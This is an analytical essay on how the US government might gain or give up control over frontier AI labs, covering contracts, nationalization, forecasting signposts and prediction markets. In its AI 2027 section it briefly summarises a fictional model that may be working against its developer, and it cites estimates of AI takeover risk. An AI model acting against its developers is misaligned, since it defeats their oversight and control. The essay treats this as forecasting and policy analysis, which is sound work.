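Defense contracting normally gives the buyer power over the seller, but a seller with no substitute can gain power over the buyer. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, President Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts. The Wall Street Journal later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. Musk was not free to walk away either. He threatened to retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts, then backed down within hours.

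A lab in SpaceX's position could regain control over terms of use, and perhaps over releases, but it would still need resources from the state. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists several that no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. The lab would have more bargaining power than the government only if the government needed its model more urgently than the lab needed these resources.

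Employees could strengthen a lab's position against a government. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A government that tried to replace a chief executive might face the same threat.

No American lab had reached this position by the end of 2026. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic within hours because OpenAI had a comparable model.

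### A rescue after the money runs out

A government might also take over a lab because investors no longer want it. Schneier and Sanders (2026) make this case in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, an August essay for The Guardian. They doubt that the labs can be profitable for long, because a frontier model is very expensive to train and loses its value within months, while open-source and Chinese developers give away models that are only slightly worse.

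If the companies collapsed, Schneier and Sanders would split each of them in two. Research and product development would go to public bodies like the national laboratories, under closer supervision by Congress. The computing operation would be run like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Researchers would have to accept civil service pay or leave. The new agencies would work on making AI useful instead of pursuing AGI.

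This recommendation depends on a collapse, but the market has since moved the other way. Anthropic completed its record public offering three months after the essay appeared, and OpenAI, though weaker, could still raise billions.

The route still matters because a collapse would remove the price as one of the main obstacles to nationalization. A bankruptcy court could also release a lab from some of its enormous commitments to buy computing power. But a richer company such as Microsoft or Google might buy the lab before the government acted. If investors had concluded that AI was a poor business, officials might also see less reason to own the lab, unless the military or much of the economy already relied on its models.

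### How a state gives control back

Governments often sell the companies they rescue. Conrail, the freight railroad Congress created from Penn Central and other bankrupt lines, began running trains in 1976. The government spent roughly $7 billion on it, then sold its shares to the public in 1987 for about $1.65 billion. An ordinary defense contractor eventually bought Comsat.

A government can also delegate. For years the Commerce Department oversaw the internet's domain name system through a contract with ICANN, a private nonprofit. It let the contract expire in 2016, and ICANN kept running the system without federal supervision. The private AI standards body that Demis Hassabis proposes could follow a similar course if officials gradually stopped supervising it.

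The courts can force the government to give up control much faster. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, though no statute authorized it. The Supreme Court ruled against him on 2 June, and the companies got their mills back. Any president who seized a frontier lab by claiming an emergency would face this precedent, but one who could cite a law such as the Defense Production Act would have a better chance.

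### The path in *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of how several arrangements might follow one another is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It follows an invented American lab called OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. The table's last column shows which rights move at each step.

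| Date in the scenario | What happens | Rights that move |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The Pentagon expands its contracts with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research | A little funding, and a priority claim on OpenBrain's work |
| February 2027 | Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on its security team | Custody becomes shared |
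| May 2027 | The Pentagon contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models | More of custody, and some research direction, since officials can exclude researchers |
| August 2027 | The White House restricts OpenBrain's internet connections and wiretaps its employees | More of custody |
| October 2027 | A leaked memo reveals that the newest model may be working against the company, and the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee | Research direction and release authority become shared |
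| November 2027, in one of two endings | The president shuts down five rival AGI projects and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain | The rivals lose control of their research; officials and executives share control of the combined project |

In *AI 2027*, officials gain much of the control that nationalization would have given them, but the state never takes ownership. A cabinet discussion touches on nationalization in February 2027, but the president's advisers from the technology industry warn that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." By November, a new committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out the AI's goals and rules.

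One arrangement turns into the other mainly through the Pentagon contract. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the footnotes that it begins as an "other transaction" agreement, the same flexible type that OpenAI signed with the Pentagon in 2025. The government later creates the Oversight Committee by amending that contract, without needing a new law.

#### Where the path looks weak

In October, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but gives up after intense employee protests. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the story, because by then OpenBrain's AI is better at research than any human, so a walkout would barely slow its work. A walkout could still embarrass the president.

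The November merger depends on the consent of the rival chief executives. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that if they resisted, taking their data centers would be a political and legal nightmare. In the story, the executives accept token payments and places in the combined project, and do not sue. A real lab would find it harder to accept such a deal now. Anthropic has public shareholders, who could sue directors for giving up most of the company's computing power for almost nothing.

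Actual events have also come in a different order. In the fictional scenario, the government gains custody first and a share of release authority last. In 2026, the real government first took temporary control of releases, without a contract, and gained very little custody. By late 2026, when the fictional Pentagon was drawing closer to the leading lab, the real Pentagon was excluding Anthropic.

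The scenario's dates deserve less weight than its sequence of events. Its creators called 2027 the single most likely year when they published it, but their median forecasts were later. They also thought events during 2027 could plausibly unfold up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

### Plans A to D

*AI 2027* follows one path. In their own discussions, people at the AI Futures Project use a set of four plans that covers a wider range of outcomes. Marsh describes these plans in a guest post on the project's blog.

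Under Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and verify each other's compliance, for example by tracking chips. Plan B has no such agreement. The US government backs a domestic effort, builds a lead of at least a year, sabotages projects that refuse to cooperate, and uses the lead to work on making AI safe. In Plan C, companies stay in charge with limited government involvement, and the leading companies care enough about safety to use part of their lead to work on it. Plan D is an open race in which the leading company is unconcerned about the danger and only a handful of its employees work on reducing it.

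Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts a similar set by political will and by how much time each plan gives for safety work. Plan A allows about ten years, Plan B one to three years, and Plan C two to nine months. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports his tentative estimate that the risk of an AI takeover falls from about 45% under Plan D to about 7% under Plan A. These are one researcher's judgments, but they explain why people who share them want the state to do more.

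The plans specify little about ownership. Plan A could work with private labs under strict regulation or with an international consortium. Plan B would require the state to direct much of the research, whether through contracts, a consortium or nationalization. Plans C and D leave the labs in private hands and differ mainly in how worried the leading company is, so the order from A to D only partly reflects how involved the government is.

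In 2025, Marsh thought Plan C or D most likely and Plan A least likely, partly because so few officials understood what the labs were trying to build. A country could still move from one plan to another. The fictional America of *AI 2027* begins close to Plan D and moves toward Plan B in the ending with the merger.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* imagines a move to Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this but does not predict it. In *Introducing Plan A*, the turning point comes when the US government realizes it has no control over events while the race continues. Such an agreement would limit both what the US government could do with its labs and what the labs could do themselves.

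### How fast institutions move

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *AI 2027* cites METR's finding that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. If the doubling time is T months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t months. The table applies both rates to the durations of several government processes.

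| Process | Duration | Doublings at four months | Doublings at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order restricting Fable 5, from arrival to shutdown | A few hours | Almost none | Almost none |
| Maximum review under the June 2026 executive order | 30 days | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Steel seizure to Supreme Court ruling | 55 days | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Deadline for the Super Intelligence Force | 120 days | 1 | 0.6 |
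| Anthropic's designation to final ruling in California | 6 months | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| A two-year effort to pass a federal law | 24 months | 6 | 3.4 |

At the faster rate, if a model could handle a two-hour task when the 120-day review began, its successor could handle a four-hour task by the end. After two years, models could handle tasks of 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. Legislators who took those two years to pass a law would be voting on rules for much more capable models than the ones they first studied. Even at the slower rate, task length would grow about elevenfold in that time.

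Fast-moving events favor whoever can act without a new law. Higgs argues that a president's freedom of action peaks in a crisis because opponents need time to organize. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect Congress and the courts to be too slow, too divided or too deferential to stop the leading lab, which leaves the White House as the only body that can. A lab's existing contracts become especially important because officials can amend them in weeks. But courts can also move quickly, as they did in the steel case, and Anthropic got a temporary order within a month of its designation.

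Rapid progress may also rule out the most ambitious kind of state control, a government-led project. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a report on a three-hour forecasting workshop, warns that such progress could leave Washington too little time to launch one. The participants' central estimate was a 34% chance that a government-led project would be the first to reach a specified level of advanced AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. A new project needs buildings, power and staff with security clearances, so fast progress makes officials more likely to take control of an existing lab than to build a rival.

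#### Limits on the effects of faster AI

One reply is that the world does not change as quickly as AI's ability to do longer tasks grows. *AI 2027* itself includes several delays, such as slow procurement holding back the Pentagon's use of OpenBrain's models. AI workers also make OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times faster, but overall progress is only about five times faster because roughly half of it comes from additional computing power, which still grows at the normal pace. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption in hospitals and banks also supports this reply.

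The reply is convincing for jobs and economic growth, where Congress probably has years to respond. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, which do not depend on wide adoption. Institutions may therefore be fast enough to tax or regulate the AI economy but too slow to decide in advance which models are safe to release.

### Changes that are hard to undo

Higgs ranks emergency measures by how well they entrench new powers. From weakest to strongest, they are new appointments, policies, agencies, statutes and court decisions. A president can dismiss an official or revoke an order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI. Repealing a statute is usually harder than passing one, because legislative procedure favors whoever wants to keep the law and few voters care about repeal. A Supreme Court precedent can last for generations. By this ranking, the appeals court's broad reading of the 2018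 supply-chain law could matter more in the long run than the exclusion of Anthropic that the court upheld.

Ownership is one of the easier rights to hand back, as the sale of Conrail shows. Custody of a model's weights is much harder to return, because if an agency or a foreign spy has copied them, nobody can prove that every copy is gone. A merger of the labs would also be difficult to reverse, because the closed companies would lose their teams, customers and data centers, and could not easily restart several model generations behind.

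Control over a superintelligent system might be impossible to reverse. In the merger ending of AI 2027, such a system is loyal to senior executives and officials, who then hold power over humanity's future. Voters could replace the officials only if the people controlling the system allowed it.

Hastings-Woodhouse therefore argues that a centralized project should keep its options open and plan from the beginning how it will end. Higgs recommends that every emergency measure expire on a fixed date, perhaps within two years. Two years may be too long for AI, since it would cover six doublings at the recent pace. A six-month limit would cover one and a half doublings, but Congress would have to vote on the same powers four times as often.

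## Signposts that tell the trajectories apart

If one arrangement can turn into another within months, forecasters need to notice the change as it happens. A signpost is an observable event that is more likely on one trajectory than on another. Many events that make headlines are not signposts. Federal agencies would buy AI for office work whether the government was about to nationalize the labs or leave them alone, so news of another purchase should hardly change anyone's forecast.

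### How far an event should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. A forecaster starts with a probability for each trajectory (the prior) and estimates how probable the event would be on each of them (the likelihood). The rule combines them into an updated probability (the posterior):

P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) ÷ [sum of P(E | T) × P(T) over all trajectories]

Suppose a lab trains a frontier model on a government-owned site under a classified contract. E is this event and T is a trajectory. "Partnership" covers both defense contracting and a consortium. Every number in this example is invented.

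| Trajectory | Prior | Likelihood of the event | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalization | 10% | 0.6 | 0.060 | 23% |
| Partnership | 45% | 0.4 | 0.180 | 69% |
| Arm's-length regulation | 35% | 0.05 | 0.0175 | 7% |
| Lab dominance | 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 2% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.2625 | 100%, before rounding |

A classified training site is most probable under nationalization, but partnership would still be three times as likely as nationalization after one appeared, because partnership was much more likely to begin with and the site is almost as probable under it. Arm's-length regulation would lose the most, falling from 35% to 7%. The site would therefore be strong evidence that the state had become deeply involved, but weak evidence about whether it would go on to take ownership.

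Now suppose that a lab signs a voluntary testing agreement, and that the likelihood of this is 0.9 on every trajectory. The forecaster multiplies each prior by 0.9 and then divides by the total, which is also 0.9, so the priors don't change. The agreement is therefore not evidence about who will control the labs, though it might make models safer.

An event that does not happen is also evidence if the forecaster has set a deadline. If the likelihoods in the table refer to the end of 2028 and no lab has trained a model on such a site by then, the probability of nationalization falls from 10% to about 5%, partnership falls from 45% to 37%, and arm's-length regulation rises to 45%. These changes are smaller because the event was not certain on any trajectory.

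Forecasters who use Bayes' rule still have to choose a prior and estimate the likelihoods themselves. One way to choose a prior is to count how often the US government controlled important technologies in the past, but the count depends on what qualifies as control. For example, forecasters have to decide whether to include a privately owned aircraft maker that worked almost entirely for the military in 1943. Forecasters with different priors can still agree on how likely each signpost is under each trajectory, and it helps if they write those likelihoods down early.

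### Twelve signposts

The thresholds below are judgments, and most are high enough that an ordinary contract or a single week of political turmoil in Washington would not cross them.

| Signpost | Threshold | Trajectory favored | Reading in December 2026 | Document to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of weights | The government holds the only complete copy of a frontier model | Nationalization, or a consortium on a federal site | Not met; labs supply copies to classified networks and keep the originals | Contract terms and court filings |
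| Power to block training | A law lets an agency stop a training run under a published standard, with appeal to a court | Arm's-length regulation | Proposals only | Bills in Congress and California |
| Unpublished release orders | Two or more in twelve months | Partnership or nationalization | One known, on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lifted after 18 days | Commerce Department letters and company statements |
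| Government board votes | Officials choose at least two voting directors of a lab | Partnership; nationalization if they choose a majority | None known | Proxy statements, which list a public company's directors |
| Defense share of revenue | Above 20% of a lab's annual revenue | Partnership | Below 1% at Anthropic, counting all government agencies | Annual reports |
| Compulsory production orders | An order under the Defense Production Act makes a lab serve the military first | Partnership; nationalization if it also overrides the lab's terms | None known; the Pentagon threatened one in February | Securities filings and lawsuits |
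| Cleared staff | Most researchers who train a lab's best model must hold clearances | Partnership or nationalization | No published count | Job advertisements and contract terms |
| Site ownership | A lab trains a frontier model on a government-owned site under a classified contract | Partnership or nationalization | None known; the Energy Department has offered land | Federal leases and contract notices |
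| Court review of designations | A higher court narrows the Pentagon's power to exclude a supplier | Arm's-length regulation | A panel upheld the exclusion 2–1; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing | The appeals court's order on that request |
| Replacing a supplier | Agencies need more than a year to move critical work to another lab | Lab dominance | The Pentagon moved most of its work in under four months | Pentagon statements and federal audits |
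| Defiance of an order | A lab ignores a final court order for 30 days without penalty | Lab dominance | None; Anthropic obeyed the Fable order within hours | Court dockets |
| Override of state laws | Congress cancels state AI safety laws and imposes no federal duties in their place | Lab dominance, through capture | Not met | Defense and spending bills |

#### Readings that need care

Revenue is the easiest signpost to check. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO* reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, the Pentagon would have to spend almost $17 billion a year to account for 20% of revenue, as much as the company earned from all its customers that quarter. Anthropic also has no urgent need for federal money to train its models,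 since Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before its public offering.

The number of cleared staff is much harder to interpret. Anthropic has a top-secret facility clearance, and The Cairo Review reports that the company has placed software engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. This shows a close working relationship with one customer, but engineers who install a model at an agency need clearances on almost any trajectory. A clearance requirement for the researchers who train the commercial model would be a better signpost, because the government could then decide who may work on it. A lab might not announce such a requirement, but it would have trouble hiding it from job applicants.

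The Pentagon's ability to replace Anthropic is the best evidence against lab dominance. By mid-June, it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), and it promised never again to rely on a single provider. The figure comes from the Pentagon's own post on X during a public quarrel, so it may be too high, and the remaining workflows could include the hardest to move. The Pentagon also made the switch when several comparable models were available, which might not last.

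A court ruling is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges could side with Anthropic on a narrow question of procedure while Washington built much closer control by other means. A ruling that the government must justify an exclusion with evidence would be more informative, because it would make it harder for the government to pressure a lab in private from then on.

Thresholds need detail, as the power to block training shows. With a published standard and an appeals process, this power resembles the FDA's power over clinical trials, but it would point toward nationalization or partnership if officials could use it without giving reasons. A headline such as "Congress lets agency halt AI training" could describe either version.

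### Signs that mislead

#### Contract ceilings

The Pentagon's initial commitment to OpenAI in 2025 was only about 1% of the agreement's $200 million ceiling. Officials have reason to set a ceiling high because that saves them from negotiating again. The federal spending database shows how much the government has committed. Even a large commitment is weaker evidence of government control if the money buys finished products, because the buyer then has little say over what a lab trains next.

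#### Speeches and dinners

Jay Clayton, who leads the president's Super Intelligence Force, said in October that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). His task force had warned the labs that it would not tolerate late reports of incidents. But El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, two days before Clayton's remark, and that President Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation.

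Friendly gestures are no more reliable. In late September, Dario Amodei had dinner with Trump. Three days later, Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic and other AI companies. A forecaster who saw only one of these events would have expected a truce or a crackdown, depending on which one it was.

Officials can sound tough or friendly for many reasons and with little risk, so their remarks are nearly as likely on one trajectory as on another. Documents that bind someone deserve more weight, such as signed orders, appropriations, contracts, and statements to investors, over which a company can be sued if they are false.

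#### Small shareholdings

A 5% stake without votes is compatible with every trajectory except full state ownership, and could come shortly before that. The administration had announced 43 deals for stakes by late October, mainly in other industries, so one more would be as much evidence of its general habits as of its plans for AI. The useful terms for a forecaster to check in the agreement are votes, board seats and vetoes. A single golden share with a veto over model releases would be far more informative than a passive stake worth $60 billion.

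### Signs that share a cause

Suppose, in the invented example, that the lab's staff must also hold security clearances. A careless forecaster might treat this as new evidence and apply the same likelihoods again. Nationalization would rise from 23% to 33%, and arm's-length regulation would fall from 7% to less than 1%. But anyone who works on a classified contract needs a clearance, so the requirement was certain once the contract existed. The correct likelihood for the second event takes the first as given:

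P(E₁ and E₂ | T) = P(E₁ | T) × P(E₂ | E₁, T)

Here the last term is 1 on every trajectory, so the clearances change nothing.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon led to a presidential order, a supply-chain designation, canceled contracts, cutoffs at civilian agencies and two lawsuits. Counting these as separate signs of a government takeover would greatly overstate the evidence, because they all stemmed from one disagreement about contract terms. Even the restriction of Fable 5 is not fully independent evidence if officials imposed it partly to punish Anthropic for that dispute.

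The four triggers in The Cairo Review, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a model that crosses a danger threshold, would create the same problem on a larger scale. A single shock could bring clearances, priority orders and a secure site within weeks. The shock would make both partnership and nationalization more likely, so later events would help tell the two apart mainly if they favored one over the other. Government contracts with the existing owners would favor partnership, while government replacement of a lab's directors would favor nationalization.

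News reports can also share a source. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* and NDTV Profit both took their figure for government revenue from one Reuters story about one prospectus, so they count as a single good source.

### What markets and forecasting sites say

*Betting on the Ballot* (HR NEWS, 2026) explains that a prediction market contract typically pays $1 if an event happens, so traders read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus collects forecasts without betting.

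Kalshi has the most direct question on government control. It resolves to yes if the US government takes "operational control of any private AI company or project" by the end of 2029. The market-tracking website PredictMarketCap listed the price at 37% in March 2026, and Octagon AI, a similar site, listed it at 40% in June.

Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* separates "hard" from "soft" nationalization. Hard nationalization means the federal government has acquired "majority ownership and voting rights in the relevant entity" or exercises comprehensive control, for example by making the staff federal employees and becoming the only legal distributor of the company's products. Soft nationalization requires federal oversight in at least two of management, operations and finance. An area counts if it meets any one of its conditions, such as two government board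 seats with votes, a federal license for large training runs, or special shares with a veto.

Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) uses the same two labels. Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* concerns whether that group will "be part of a nationalized organization", whenever AGI arrives. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* defines control as "direct managerial authority of OpenAI or over its major technologies", which must be dominant but need not be complete.

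| Question | Probability | Date of the figure | Forecasters or traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control of any AI company or project before 2030 (Kalshi, via Octagon AI) | 40% | 7 June 2026 | Not given; 419 contracts traded |
| Hard nationalization of any frontier company by 2030 (Manifold) | 47% | 13 September 2025 | Apparently 9 |
| Soft nationalization of any frontier company by 2030 (Manifold) | 78% | 13 September 2025 | Apparently 9 |
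| Hard nationalization of any frontier company by 2030 (Metaculus) | 40% | November 2025 | 2 |
| Soft nationalization of any frontier company by 2030 (Metaculus) | 75% | November 2025 | 2 |
| First AGI group belongs to a nationalized organization (Metaculus) | 12% | 31 December 2024 | 69 |
| Government control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 (Manifold) | 37% | 30 November 2024 | Apparently 67 |

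#### How much the numbers are worth

These markets and polls are very thin. If each of Kalshi's 419 contracts paid $1, the total payout would be $419, so one person with a modest sum could have moved the price. The price fell nine points on 16 April and rose nine points two days later for no apparent reason. Prices in busier markets can be wrong too. The Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, analyzed 645 primary elections and found that underdogs in competitive races won roughly 30% more often than Kalshi's prices implied, according to HR NEWS.

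The figures are also old. The most recent is from five days before the government restricted Fable 5, and most are from before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Opinion on this subject can shift quickly. Manifold records a 15-point rise in its OpenAI question when Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* came out, although the essay didn't change who controlled the company.

The two Metaculus forecasters may have wrongly treated linked events as independent. They gave separate chances of soft nationalization for four named labs and for "other" firms, ranging from 12% to 34%. If these five outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one would be 75%, the same figure they gave for any company. The same calculation for hard nationalization gives 43%, close to their 40%. But a crisis or law that led the government to take over one lab would probably affect others, so the outcomes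 would tend to occur together. Given the same separate forecasts, the chance of at least one would then be lower.

The 12% forecast has the most participants and comes closest to the question of who will control the labs near AGI. It is compatible with the higher figures, because a government could take over a small, bankrupt AI company in 2029 and have nothing to do with the first AGI. Manifold's definition of a frontier company makes this more likely, because its training threshold is 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's. The workshop that gave a government-led project a 34% chance of reaching advanced AI first asked a different question, since such a project need not own any existing lab.

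#### What the questions count and leave out

"Operational control" in the Kalshi question could mean several things. The Fable order took a product away from customers, but Anthropic's managers kept running the company and its research. A trader who thinks "project" covers a single model might conclude that the order almost met the question's terms, while one who takes "operational control" to mean daily management would conclude that it was not close.

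Manifold's soft nationalization category is so broad that it overlaps with arm's-length regulation. If Congress required a federal license for large training runs and placed permanent government examiners in every lab, as it does with banks, the question could resolve to yes even though private owners would still run the labs under published rules. A high probability of soft nationalization under this definition therefore partly reflects an expectation of strict regulation. The Fable order arguably met one operational condition, government approval for foreign customers, but only for 18 days.

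Another Manifold question, *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized*, excludes a relationship that is "only similar to that between the government and military contractors". This avoids confusing nationalization with defense contracting, but the market therefore provides no probability for a contractor relationship, which is one of the main rival forecasts. None of these questions covers a consortium, custody of the weights, terms of use or a lab that captures its regulator.

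Markets on government shareholdings are clearer but less useful. On 18 May 2026, Polymarket gave a 13% chance that the federal government would take a stake in OpenAI by the end of the year, and a 26% chance for Anthropic (Orrery, *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI?* and *Will the US federal government take a stake in Anthropic PBC?*). The OpenAI market requires a completed deal or a binding agreement, so Trump's expressions of interest in June did not count (Struct, a site that displays the contract). Kalshi's contracts on stakes count voting shares, warrants and convertible debt. A market with those terms would pay out the same for a passive stake as for one that gave officials real power.

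Two older Metaculus questions, listed alongside one by Barnett (2023), bear on the regulatory path. Fifty-six forecasters gave an 85% chance of a US law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030. Twenty-nine gave a 45% chance of mandatory evaluations for catastrophic risk by accredited bodies before 2035. The evaluations would be the better signpost, because a cybersecurity law would do little to distinguish regulation from a takeover. A government that planned to take over the labs would want their models guarded at least as well as one that planned to regulate them.

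### Tests with dates

| Date | Test | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Usually December, every year | Defense authorization act | Changes to the Pentagon's power to exclude suppliers, or an override of state AI laws |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | A federal lawsuit against it, and how labs handle their first incident reports |
| February 2027 | Super Intelligence Force recommendations | A request for a new law, or greater use of existing powers |
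| 2028 | First Illinois audits | Whether they take place, and what happens to a lab that does badly |

#### The defense authorization act

Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than sixty years, so individual clauses can be informative but the act's passage is not. A clause requiring every AI supplier to permit all lawful uses would turn Hegseth's contract demand into law and favor partnership on the military's terms. A clause limiting supply-chain exclusions to foreign adversaries would restore much of what Anthropic lost in court. Funding for a classified training site would bring the site signpost closer to being met. Congress can also attach unrelated measures to the act. In late 2025, Republican leaders tried to use it to override state AI laws but had to drop the idea. A later attempt would cross the capture threshold if it succeeded without replacing the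 state duties with federal ones.

#### The RAISE Act

New York's law taking effect will reveal little by itself, because large labs already comply with a similar law in California. The first serious incident will be a better test, since the lab will have 72 hours to report it. A prompt report followed by a public response from the state would fit arm's-length regulation. If a lab hid an incident and was fined at most $1 million, the law would look weak, though a small fine would not prove capture. The Justice Department might also sue to block the law, and the ruling would show how much control states can exercise while Congress does nothing.

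#### The task force report

The task force's 120-day deadline depends on when the count starts. Counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October gives 1 February. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter, and arrives at 12 February.

The task force will assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter also asks how agencies could respond better to incidents "under existing authorities". If the task force recommends only ways to use those authorities, its report will point toward the improvised control of June 2026, because they include the export law that officials apparently used against Fable. If it recommends a statute with published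 standards, arm's-length regulation would be more likely, especially if the new Democratic Congress took up the proposal.

Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). That could lead to either regulation or capture. Observers can judge which is more likely by checking whether a federal agency can reject the body's rules and whether the labs choose its directors.

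A recommendation that labs report incidents is the most likely outcome, since the task force has already given Emil Michael the job of building a reporting system, according to Stan. It is also the least informative, because officials would want early warnings on nearly every trajectory. Who receives the reports would matter more. If they went mainly to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, the labs' most demanding customers would also know the most about the labs' failures.

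#### The Illinois audits

The audits due in Illinois in 2028 will test whether outside checks can work without a federal law. Auditors will need access to the models a lab uses internally, since a lab could keep its most capable system off the market. If Congress cancels the audits in favor of stricter national inspections, control will have moved to a federal regulator. If it cancels them after heavy lobbying and requires nothing else, capture will become considerably more likely.
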